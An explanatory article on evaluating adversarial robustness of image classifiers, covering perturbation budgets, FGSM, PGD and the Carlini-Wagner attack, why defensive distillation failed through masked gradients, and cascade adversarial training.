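# Does claimed adversarial robustness survive strong optimisation-based attacks?

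## What does a claim of adversarial robustness say?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately makes small changes to its inputs. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which give a picture one label from a fixed list. Since 2013, researchers have known how to make an accurate classifier fail by changing a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference. They have proposed many defences, but few have lasted. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) observed that most papers proposing a defence are soon shown to be wrong, and attributed this largely to the difficulty of testing defences.

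### Classifiers, losses and datasets

An image classifier is usually a neural network: a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights, that turns the pixel values of an image x into one score per class. These scores are the logits, z₁, z₂ and so on. A last step, the softmax, converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit.

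Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, J(x, y) = −log p(y|x), where x is the image and y is its correct class. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 99%, the loss is 0.01; at 1%, it is 4.6. Ordinary training lowers this loss only on unmodified images. An attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. Backpropagation, which training uses to compute how the loss changes with each weight, can also compute how it changes with each pixel.

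Most published results use two small datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 grey pixels with values from 0 to 255 (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). CIFAR-10, which is harder, has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each image is 32 by 32 pixels in three colour channels, so a classifier receives 3,072 numbers. Some papers also use ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

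### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The name comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which found such inputs for every network it studied. These changes reduce accuracy far more than random noise does. On MNIST, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced classifiers' accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left accuracy at 51%, even though people could hardly read the digits.

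To say what "slightly" means, researchers fix a distance and a perturbation budget ε, the largest change an attacker may make. A modified image x′ then counts as an adversarial example if its distance from x is at most ε and the model gets it wrong. Two distances dominate:

- L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel value, max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|. It puts no limit on how many values change.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, √Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)², which adds up the changes over the whole image.

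Papers give L-infinity budgets on a pixel scale of either 0 to 255 or 0 to 1. Dividing a budget on the first scale by 255 converts it to the second.

| Budget, pixels 0 to 255 | Budget, pixels 0 to 1 | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4/255 = 0.0157 | ImageNet; a milder test on CIFAR-10 |
| 8 | 8/255 = 0.031 | CIFAR-10 |
| 76.5 | 0.3 | MNIST |

An L2 budget needs a different scale from an L-infinity budget. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, uses 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the L2 limit. Moving one value by 0.5 stays within the L2 limit but is about 16 times the L-infinity limit. Each budget allows changes that the other forbids, so a robustness result under one does not establish robustness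 under the other.

The budget must also be small enough that the correct label stays the same. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. An attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn all images into the same flat grey, which no classifier can tell apart, so the 70% reflected a weak attack. On MNIST, a budget as large as 0.3 still preserves the label because nearly all pixels are black or white.

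Real attackers don't have to stay within either distance. They can rotate an object or put a sticker on it. Carlini and colleagues therefore call this way of restricting the attacker "highly limited", but defend it as a minimum test because a model that fails under tiny pixel changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and every detail of its defence. This assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a system should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works. The US standards institute NIST (2025) gives a similar reason in its taxonomy of attacks: few real attackers know so much, but white-box attacks test a system against the worst case.

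A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals, though some can query the model. A common black-box attack is the transfer attack. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) define it as making adversarial examples on a source network and then measuring the accuracy of a different target network on them. When the source and target are the same network, the attack is white-box.

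Transfer attacks work because different networks often misclassify the same inputs, but how often varies greatly with the pair. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments, a network with two hidden layers misclassified 48.1% of the examples made on one linear classifier, but 2% of those made with smaller changes on another. A model can therefore appear robust to transfer attacks simply because its weaknesses differ from the source model's. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that lost almost no accuracy under a transfer attack but had a true accuracy of 0% within the same perturbation budget.

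### A claim that an experiment can contradict

An example of a complete robustness claim is that a network correctly classifies at least 50% of the CIFAR-10 test images against an attacker who knows its weights and defence and has an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The percentage classified correctly under attack is the robust accuracy. Finding adversarial examples within that budget for more than half of the test images would refute the claim.

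The number is meaningless if any part of the claim is left out. The same 50% at a budget of 2/255 would be a much weaker result. An attack must also meet the terms of the claim to break the defence. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to be robust to L2 changes of up to 1.5. A successful attack with L-infinity changes of 0.1 would be informative but would not break the defence, because the claim doesn't cover L-infinity distance.

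A claim of robustness should also state the network's accuracy on unmodified images. A network that labels every image "cat" scores 10% on CIFAR-10, because a tenth of the test images are cats, and no attack can lower that score. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against a strong attack sometimes learned to give every image the same label.

### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose a linear model scores a CIFAR-10 image by multiplying each of its 3,072 inputs by a weight and adding up the results. Each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who can change each input by up to 4/255, or about 0.0157, lowers the score most by decreasing every input with a positive weight and increasing every input with a negative weight, each by the full amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0157 × 0.01 = 0.000157, but all 3,072 together lower it by about 0.48.

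Now suppose the score is the margin between the correct class and one rival, and it starts at 0.4. With only these two classes, the softmax gives the correct class a probability of 60%. The attack lowers the margin by 0.48 to −0.08, which reduces the probability to 48% and flips the label. If the attacker had picked the direction of each change by coin toss, most of the contributions would have cancelled, and the margin would typically have shifted by 0.0087, about 55 times less.

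*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that small changes to many inputs can add up to a large shift in a linear model's output. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the worst-case shift is ε·m·n, which grows with n even though no input changes by more than ε. The paper also proposes that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave in a nearly linear way. This proposal has held up less well, as *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) finds that, along a line through the input, a network switches between linear pieces more often in the adversarial direction than in random ones. The calculation shows that having many inputs is enough to make a linear model fragile, but it does not settle why deep networks are.

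### Three attacks that follow the gradient

The linear view did yield a cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

The attacker computes the gradient ∇ₓ J, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each input value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and multiplying by ε gives a perturbation that changes every input value by the full budget. For a linear model with two classes, this is the worst change the budget allows, though it may not be enough to cause an error. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell threes from sevens in MNIST. It misclassified 1.6% of the unmodified images and 99% of the FGSM images at a budget of 0.25. A deeper network misclassified under 1% of clean digits and 89.4% of attacked ones.

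On a deep network FGSM is a gamble, since the gradient at x describes the loss only near x and the step may land where that description no longer holds. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, split the step into many small ones. Iterative FGSM starts from x⁰ = x and repeats

xᵗ⁺¹ = Clip( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xᵗ, y)) )

Each round computes a fresh gradient at the current image and takes a step of size α. The clipping function then resets any value that is more than ε from the original or outside the legal range of 0 to 255. Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1 on that scale and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 5 steps for a budget of 4 and 10 for a budget of 8. This is slightly more than the number needed to reach the edge of the allowed region, and they chose it partly to save computing time.

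Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, looks almost the same:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xᵗ, y)) )

Here Π stands for projection, which moves a point that has left the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. For an L-infinity budget, projection and clipping are the same operation. PGD adds a random starting point inside the region, and often several restarts from different points, so that the result does not depend on one unlucky path. It also tends to run for more steps. In their hardest CIFAR-10 test, Mądry and colleagues took 20 steps of size 2 under a budget of 8, more than enough to cross the region from one side to the other. For an L2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign, and projects onto a ball instead of a box.

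All three attacks also have a targeted version, in which the attacker picks a wrong class and lowers the loss for that class. Unlike these three, the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

### Why a failed attack proves little

Mądry and colleagues attacked the same CIFAR-10 architecture with FGSM and PGD at a perturbation budget of 8/255, once after ordinary training and once after training on FGSM examples.

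| Training | Unmodified images | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |

Someone who tested the second network only with FGSM would have reported near-perfect robustness. The network even does better on FGSM-attacked images than on clean ones, because FGSM produces a narrow set of changes that the network had learned to recognise. But PGD found adversarial examples for every test image.

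The true robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. There are far too many such changes to try them all. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact figure is NP-hard, which in practice means infeasible at scale, even for single-layer networks. An attack tries only a tiny fraction of the changes. If it finds an adversarial example, the model is not robust on that image. If it finds none, the image is counted as robust, whether or not an adversarial example exists. These errors can only raise the measured robust accuracy, so it is an upper bound on the true one, and a better attack can only lower it. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, known as certified robustness.

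Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method can. Random trials are not enough to show this. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails once in a billion.

Uesato and colleagues use the term "obscurity" for the gap between measured and true robustness, which is the extent to which a model has adversarial examples that a particular attack fails to find. Obscurity can account for most of the measured robustness. PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up an image before classifying it, scored 75% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in the original style of evaluation, but below 10% when Uesato and colleagues attacked it with a search that needs no gradients. They suggest asking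 of any such evaluation whether the attack would have found adversarial examples if the model had them.

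## How does the Carlini-Wagner attack work?

Carlini and Wagner designed their attack in 2016 to test defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of an earlier attack from about 95% to 0.5%. The new attack still found an adversarial example for every image on networks trained this way. Unlike FGSM and PGD, which use the cross-entropy loss and work within a fixed budget, it searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification and uses a loss defined directly on the logits. Later papers often use only the logit-based loss but still label the attack "CW" in their tables.

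### From a constraint to a weighted sum

The attacker picks an image x and a wrong class t, and looks for the change δ that solves this problem:

minimise D(x, x + δ) such that C(x + δ) = t and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

D is a distance, C gives the network's label, and the last condition keeps every pixel value within the valid range. An attacker who will accept any wrong label solves the problem once for each wrong class and uses the smallest change found.

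Gradient methods can't handle the condition on the label, because a label stays constant over a whole region and then jumps. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace it with a function f that varies smoothly almost everywhere and falls to zero or below once the network answers t. They then move f into the quantity to minimise:

minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ)

The constant c > 0 sets how much extra distance is acceptable for a given fall in f. For a suitable c, the solution of this problem also solves the original one. Szegedy and colleagues had already used a weighted sum of this kind in 2013, with cross-entropy as f. Carlini and Wagner asked whether another f would work better.

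### Seven candidates and one winner

Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives on MNIST, and the table below gives the results for randomly chosen target classes. Zᵢ is the logit of class i, and Fᵢ is its softmax probability. The printed formulas for f₁ and f₅ contain small errors, so the table describes those two in words.

| Objective | Definition | Mean L2 change | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
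| f₁ | cross-entropy for class t, shifted by a constant | 4.35 | 100% |
| f₂ | max(largest other probability − Fₜ, 0) | 3.22 | 44% |
| f₃ | a smoothed f₂ | 3.47 | 44% |
| f₄ | max(0.5 − Fₜ, 0) | 4.03 | 55% |
| f₅ | another logarithm of Fₜ | 3.58 | 100% |
| f₆ | max(largest other logit − Zₜ, 0) | 3.47 | 100% |
| f₇ | a smoothed f₆ | 3.53 | 100% |

The averages include only successful attacks, so the low average for f₂ comes from the easier 44% of cases. Carlini and Wagner chose f₆, the logit margin, which succeeded every time with the smallest or nearly the smallest changes.

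Carlini and Wagner report that the best and worst objectives differ by a factor of three, and they name cross-entropy as the worst. But in their measurements, cross-entropy always succeeded, and its changes were only 1.2 to 1.3 times as large as those of f₆. The objectives that use probabilities directly, f₂, f₃ and f₄, did worse. They often failed, and in some settings their successful changes were about four times as large as those of f₆.

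Carlini and Wagner explain the differences through the constant c. Along a straight line from an image to its adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly. Its probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat around the original image and steep near the adversarial example. On the flat part, a small step barely reduces f but still increases the distance, so the search leaves the original image only if c is very large (about a million on average for f₄). Once the search reaches the steep part, such a large c makes the distance term negligible, and the search takes the quickest route to misclassification even if a closer adversarial example exists. They report an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, a ratio of about half a million. The logit margin changes at a much steadier rate, so a single c can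 work along the whole path.

They also apply this explanation to cross-entropy, where it fits less well. While Fₜ is small, −log Fₜ falls almost linearly as the target's logit rises, because the logarithm undoes the flattening. This may be why cross-entropy did only slightly worse in the comparison.

### Legal pixels, the search over c, and κ

To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack changes variables. It writes each pixel of the modified image as

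xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

and searches over w, which can take any value. A w of 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5, a w of 2 gives 0.98, and even a huge w never takes the pixel above 1. The complete L2 attack is then:

minimise ‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖² + c · f(½(tanh(w) + 1))

f(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

The tanh is convenient, but the attack's strength doesn't depend on it. Carlini and Wagner tried two alternatives. Clipping the pixels after every step can disturb optimisers that use momentum. Clipping them inside the objective can leave the search stuck, because a pixel that has gone past its limit gets no gradient to bring it back. With f₆ and random targets, the mean change was 3.47 with the tanh, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective.

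The choice of c matters more. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded but changed the image more than necessary. The attack therefore uses binary search to look for the smallest c that works, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure. When comparing objectives, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each attack and ran 10,000 gradient steps for each value, a total of 200,000 steps for one image and one target, compared with 20 steps in the hardest CIFAR-10 test that Mądry and colleagues ran with PGD. Most of these steps were a precaution, since the optimiser usually came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000.

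The attack can start from several random points near the image, in case one path ends in a poor local minimum. It also rounds the finished image to whole pixel values from 0 to 255. Sometimes the changes are so small that rounding undoes them, and the attack then adjusts single pixels until the image is misclassified again.

The parameter κ (kappa) controls how confident the misclassification must be. With κ = 0, f stops falling as soon as the target class's logit equals the highest logit among the other classes, so the attack ends at the boundary between two classes. With κ = 20, f keeps falling until the target's logit is 20 higher than any other. The change to the input is then larger, but more likely to fool other networks too. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data and tested adversarial examples made for one on the other. The success rate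 rose roughly linearly with κ and came close to 100% at κ = 20.

### The L-infinity version

The same method fails if D is the L-infinity distance. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The L-infinity distance is the larger change, 0.50, so its gradient acts only on the first pixel. The next step may shrink that change to 0.49 while the gradient of f raises the other to 0.50. The search can keep swapping the two values indefinitely without reducing the distance.

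Carlini and Wagner's solution is to penalise every change above a threshold τ (tau):

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

With τ = 0.45, the penalty reduces the changes to both pixels at once. The threshold τ starts at 1. If the search finds an adversarial example with every change below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. Otherwise it stops. After 33 reductions, τ is about 0.031, the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The attack starts c at a very low value and doubles it after each failure.

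On undefended CIFAR-10 networks, this elaborate procedure did little better than iterative FGSM. Carlini and Wagner gave iterative FGSM a fair chance by searching for the smallest budget at which it succeeded. Both attacks succeeded on every image, with these mean L-infinity changes:

| Target class | CW | Iterative FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest for each image | 0.0092 | 0.0078 |
| Random | 0.013 | 0.014 |
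| Hardest for each image | 0.019 | 0.023 |

Under an L-infinity budget, iterative FGSM needed smaller changes than the CW attack for the easiest target, which is the relevant case when the attacker will accept any wrong label. It was also about ten times faster. The CW attack is therefore worth using under L-infinity mainly on networks where gradients of the usual loss are useless. Under L2, the CW attack's mean change for the easiest target was 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool, an earlier attack that treats the network as linear at each step.

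### Defensive distillation

Distillation originally meant training a small network to imitate a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a defence by using two networks of the same size. Their method relies on a softmax with a temperature T:

Fᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and a higher temperature evens out the probabilities. The logits (5, 1, 0) give 97.6%, 1.8% and 0.7% at T = 1, but 34%, 33% and 33% at T = 100. Defensive distillation has four steps:

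1. Train a first network at a high temperature.
2. Label every training image with that network's probabilities instead of a single class.
3. Train a second network on these labels at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network into use.

Papernot and colleagues observed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the output less sensitive to the input. They expected the second network to keep this low sensitivity in its weights after the temperature returned to 1. They tested the defence with an attack that changes a few input values by a large amount, at most 112 of the 784 on MNIST. The attack's success rate fell steeply as the training temperature rose.

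| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on unmodified images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Papernot and colleagues also measured the gradients that the attack followed. At T = 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. They took this as evidence that distillation had made the network smoother, and thought it was unclear how an attacker who knew about the defence could adapt to it. But they had computed the gradients with 32-bit numbers, which lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and soon round to zero, so the measurement was at least as consistent with gradients too small for the computer to represent.

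The argument about sensitivity fails because the logits don't stay fixed. A network trained at T = 100 has its logits divided by 100 before the softmax, so it learns logits about 100 times larger to give confident answers during training. When the temperature returns to 1, the softmax receives these larger logits undivided. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of the logits for each image and found that the sum averaged 5.8 without distillation and 482 with it.

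### A worked example

Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 never changes the label it gives an image, so the scaled network has exactly the same adversarial examples as the original. For example, if the logits for an image change from (5, 1, 0) to (500, 100, 0), the network still chooses the first class, which is correct.

An attacker can raise the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to each logit is the model's probability for that class, minus 1 if that class is correct. An attacker can instead raise the margin loss z₂ − z₁, where z₁ is the logit of the correct class and z₂ is the logit of a wrong class. Its gradient is −1 with respect to z₁ and 1 with respect to z₂.

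| Logits | Cross-entropy gradient | Margin gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 0) | (−0.024, 0.018, 0.007) | (−1, 1, 0) |
| (500, 100, 0) | (0, 0, 0) in 32-bit arithmetic | (−1, 1, 0) |

In the second row, the exact probability of the second class is e⁻⁴⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴. A 32-bit number can't represent anything that small, so it becomes 0. The probability of the correct class becomes exactly 1, and 1 − 1 is 0. Backpropagation multiplies these zeros by the gradients of the logits, so every pixel's gradient is zero too. FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's sign, so a small gradient wouldn't have stopped them, but the sign of zero is zero, so the image doesn't change.

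The loss of precision starts well before the lead reaches 400. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) calculates that standard 32-bit software rounds the correct class's gradient to zero once its logit leads by about 16.6. The other classes' gradients stay nonzero until the lead reaches about 88. The paper's improved formula keeps the correct class's gradient nonzero up to the same point, but not at 400.

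Whether the gradient is usable also depends on which loss the attacker chooses and how the software computes it. An attacker can instead lower the cross-entropy loss for the second class, as in a targeted attack. For the logits (500, 100, 0), the gradient of that loss is (1, −1, 0), which is usable if the software computes the logarithm of the softmax in one step. If the software computes the softmax first, the second class's probability rounds to 0 and the gradient is lost. Carlini and Wagner say the attack of Szegedy and colleagues failed on distilled networks because the softmax gradients vanished.

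The attacker can easily fix this by dividing the logits by T before the softmax, which turns (500, 100, 0) back into (5, 1, 0), or by using the margin, as the CW attack does. The margin is 100 times larger on the second network, but the search over c compensates by finding a value 100 times smaller.

### How the defence fell

Carlini and Wagner (2016) first divided the logits by T in July 2016, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, when they adapted the attack that Papernot and colleagues had used. They also took gradients of the softmax output and changed the rule for choosing pixels. Against a network distilled at T = 100 on MNIST, the modified attack reached its chosen target class for 96.4% of images, changing 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels, so distillation had given no protection against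 it.

The same month, two of the defence's inventors, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), published further evidence for it in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*. They attacked MNIST networks using FGSM with a budget of 0.3, and the success rate was 88.03% without distillation and under 1.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner's distilled MNIST network misclassified 0.9% of unmodified digits, so a success rate under 1.5% is close to what an attack would achieve if it left most images unchanged. Vanishing gradients may not fully explain this failure, because Carlini and Wagner found that FGSM still failed after they divided the logits by T, and they could not say why.

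The full CW attack then succeeded on 100% of images against distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, under every distance tried. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value, although the attack did need larger changes to the images. On CIFAR-10, with random targets, the mean L2 change rose from 0.33 to 0.60 and the mean L-infinity change from 0.013 to 0.023, which is still within the usual budget of 0.031. The increases on MNIST were proportionally smaller, from 1.76 to 2.2 and from 0.16 to 0.18. Raising the distillation temperature did not help either. Across MNIST networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100, the correlation between temperature and the size of the change was −0.05.

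Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using its gradients, by making high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended MNIST network and transferring them to a distilled one. At κ = 40, all of the examples worked. If a defence only hides its gradients, an attacker can use another network's gradients instead.

A year later, Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that attackers could evade the original method. They attributed its failure to distillation masking the network's gradients without correcting its errors. They proposed a variant that keeps the temperature at 1 and adds a class for suspicious inputs, and described their evaluation of it as preliminary. Rounding is one of several causes of masked gradients, and a later section covers the others.

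### Two procedures with one name

The original CW attack searches for the smallest change. Many later papers use "CW" for PGD with the margin loss in place of cross-entropy:

L(x) = max{Zᵢ(x) : i ≠ y} − Z_y(x)

This version has no constant c, no tanh and no threshold τ. It succeeds when L rises above zero, and it is not designed to keep the change smaller than ε.

In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) show the effect of the loss alone by running 100 steps of PGD against published defences, once with cross-entropy and once with the margin loss. On one CIFAR-10 defence, which shapes the boundaries between classes during training, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 79.12% with cross-entropy and 40.07% with the margin loss. On most other CIFAR-10 defences, the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by one to three percentage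 points. It was slightly less effective than cross-entropy on three CIFAR-10 defences and all five MNIST defences.

The 39-point drop has the same cause as the failure on distilled networks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) examined the same defence and found that almost every pixel had a cross-entropy gradient of exactly zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD effective again. Yu and colleagues automated this by dividing the logits by the current gap between the top two classes, and cross-entropy then gave 40.15%, practically the same as the margin loss. The margin loss is not fully protected against rescaling either, since its gradient scales with the logits and could also round to zero at an extreme enough scale.

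The two procedures also produce different kinds of result. PGD at a fixed budget gives a yes or no for each image. The smallest-change search gives a distance d(x), the size of the smallest successful change it found, with d(x) = 0 for an image that the network already gets wrong. Robust accuracy at any budget follows from these distances:

robust accuracy at ε = (number of images with d(x) > ε) / (number of images)

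Suppose the search returns L-infinity distances of 0, 0.012, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.050 for five images. At a budget of 8/255, or 0.031, the attack fails on two images, so robust accuracy is 40%. At 4/255, or 0.016, it fails on three, so robust accuracy is 60%. One run gives the whole curve of accuracy against budget, whereas a fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each point. The ranking of defences can change with the budget. When Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places.

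As with PGD, a weak search makes the network look more robust than it is. If the smallest successful change for an image is 0.030 but the search only finds one of 0.033, the image wrongly counts as robust at 0.031. A robustness claim normally covers every wrong label, so d(x) must be the minimum over all target classes. Using distances for random targets would also overstate robustness.

With no limit on the size of the change, an attack should succeed on every image, even against a good defence, so a 100% success rate does not by itself show that a defence is weak. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median distance for such attacks instead. The evidence against defensive distillation was that the successful changes were small.

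The CW attack must balance distance against misclassification throughout its search for the smallest change. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) gives this as the reason why CW needs many more steps than the paper's own method, which adjusts the size limit as it goes and has no constant c to tune. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found that different implementations of the same attack could give significantly different results. They also found five programming errors. Two results labelled "CW" may therefore differ in the procedure, the number of steps and the code, even when the network and the budget are the same.

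## What is left of cascade adversarial training under the Carlini-Wagner attack?

Cascade adversarial training, a defence that Na and colleagues proposed in 2017, trains a network partly on adversarial examples made against an earlier defended network. Na and colleagues tested it with FGSM, iterative FGSM and the CW attack, so their own results show how much of the measured robustness survives a longer search. Their main CIFAR-10 network classified 69.1% of images correctly under FGSM at a budget of 16/255. At a quarter of that budget, it withstood the CW attack on 15 of 100 images.

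### One-step adversarial training

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, labelled with the correct class, to the images a network learns from. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied it to ImageNet with a one-step attack. They repeated these steps throughout training:

1. Take a batch of 32 training images.
2. Replace 16 of them with adversarial examples made against the network in its current state.
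3. Adjust the weights to lower the average loss on the batch, giving each adversarial example 0.3 times the weight of an unmodified image.

Their attack is a targeted variant of FGSM. It steps towards the class that the network considers least likely, y_LL:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y_LL))

Each training image had its own perturbation budget, drawn from values up to 16/255, because networks trained at a single budget became robust only to that budget.

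One-step adversarial training worked against the attack used in training. At 16/255, it raised accuracy under that attack from 29.5% with ordinary training to 73.9%, and accuracy on unmodified images fell by less than a percentage point. Against the iterative version of the same attack, it raised accuracy only from 0.7% to 1.5%, and even at 2/255 only from 23.3% to 29.1%. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, but this took more computing time and brought no benefit.

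Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, trace this failure to the training loss, which includes only the examples that the one-step attack finds. A network can lower that loss by becoming robust, but also by developing a loss surface that curves sharply around each image. With such a surface, the gradient at the image leads to a harmless change while harmful changes remain nearby.

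An attack built to test this spends half its budget on a random step and the other half on a step along the sign of the gradient computed there. Against an ImageNet network with one-step adversarial training, it raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8% at the same total budget. An attack with two gradient steps and no random step reached only 58.3%, so a random first step helped the attacker more than a step along the network's own gradient. The network's gradients averaged 0.17 in size, compared with 0.10 on an ordinary network, so they had not vanished as they do on a distilled network, but they pointed in a poor direction. According to *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020), early in one-step training FGSM raises the loss about as much as PGD does, and a large gap appears only later.

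Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training as a remedy. It trains the network on one-step examples made against several already trained networks as well as against itself. The network can't weaken the examples made against the others because its training doesn't affect them. For one ImageNet architecture, the highest error rate across 20 transfer attacks fell from 34.5% to 27.0%. White-box iterative attacks remained about as effective as before.

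### Training against a defended network

Na and colleagues started from an observation about transfer. They trained 20-layer CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary training and with one-step adversarial training, and then trained a second pair from different starting weights. They made iterative FGSM examples at 16/255 on the second pair and measured the accuracy of the first pair on them:

| Target network | Examples from an ordinary network | Examples from a one-step-trained network |
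|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.7% | 60.1% |
| One-step-trained | 55.8% | 28.5% |

Low accuracy means the examples transferred well, which they did mainly between networks trained the same way. Na and colleagues also found that perturbations from two defended networks resembled each other more than those from a defended and an ordinary network, but the correlations were weak, below 0.1.

If examples made against one defended network fool the next one too, training on them might remove weaknesses that the two share. Cascade adversarial training does this in three steps:

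1. Train a first network with one-step adversarial training and an extra loss term, the pivot loss.
2. Make iterative FGSM examples against this network from the training images, at budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and so on up to 16/255.
3. Train a second network on a mixture of these examples, new one-step examples made against its own current state, and unmodified images.

Ensemble adversarial training also borrows examples from other networks, but those networks have no defence and the examples come from a one-step attack.

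The observation behind the method weakens as networks get deeper. Na and colleagues ran their main experiments on 110-layer networks. At that depth, a one-step-trained network correctly classified 73.2% of the iterative examples from another one-step-trained network, compared with 28.5% at 20 layers. They attribute this to large networks having more freedom, so that two training runs can end in different states. They therefore give both networks in the cascade the same starting weights, taken from a short period of shared training. With shared starting weights, 20-layer defended networks correctly classified only 13% to 18% of each other's iterative examples.

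### The pivot loss

The pivot loss penalises a network for representing an image and its adversarial version differently. It compares their embeddings, which here are the network's outputs just before the softmax, in effect its logits. The complete training loss is:

L = [ Σ J(xᵢ, yᵢ) + λ Σ J(x′ᵢ, yᵢ) ] / [ (m − k) + λk ] + λ₂ Σ ‖E′ᵢ − Eᵢ‖²

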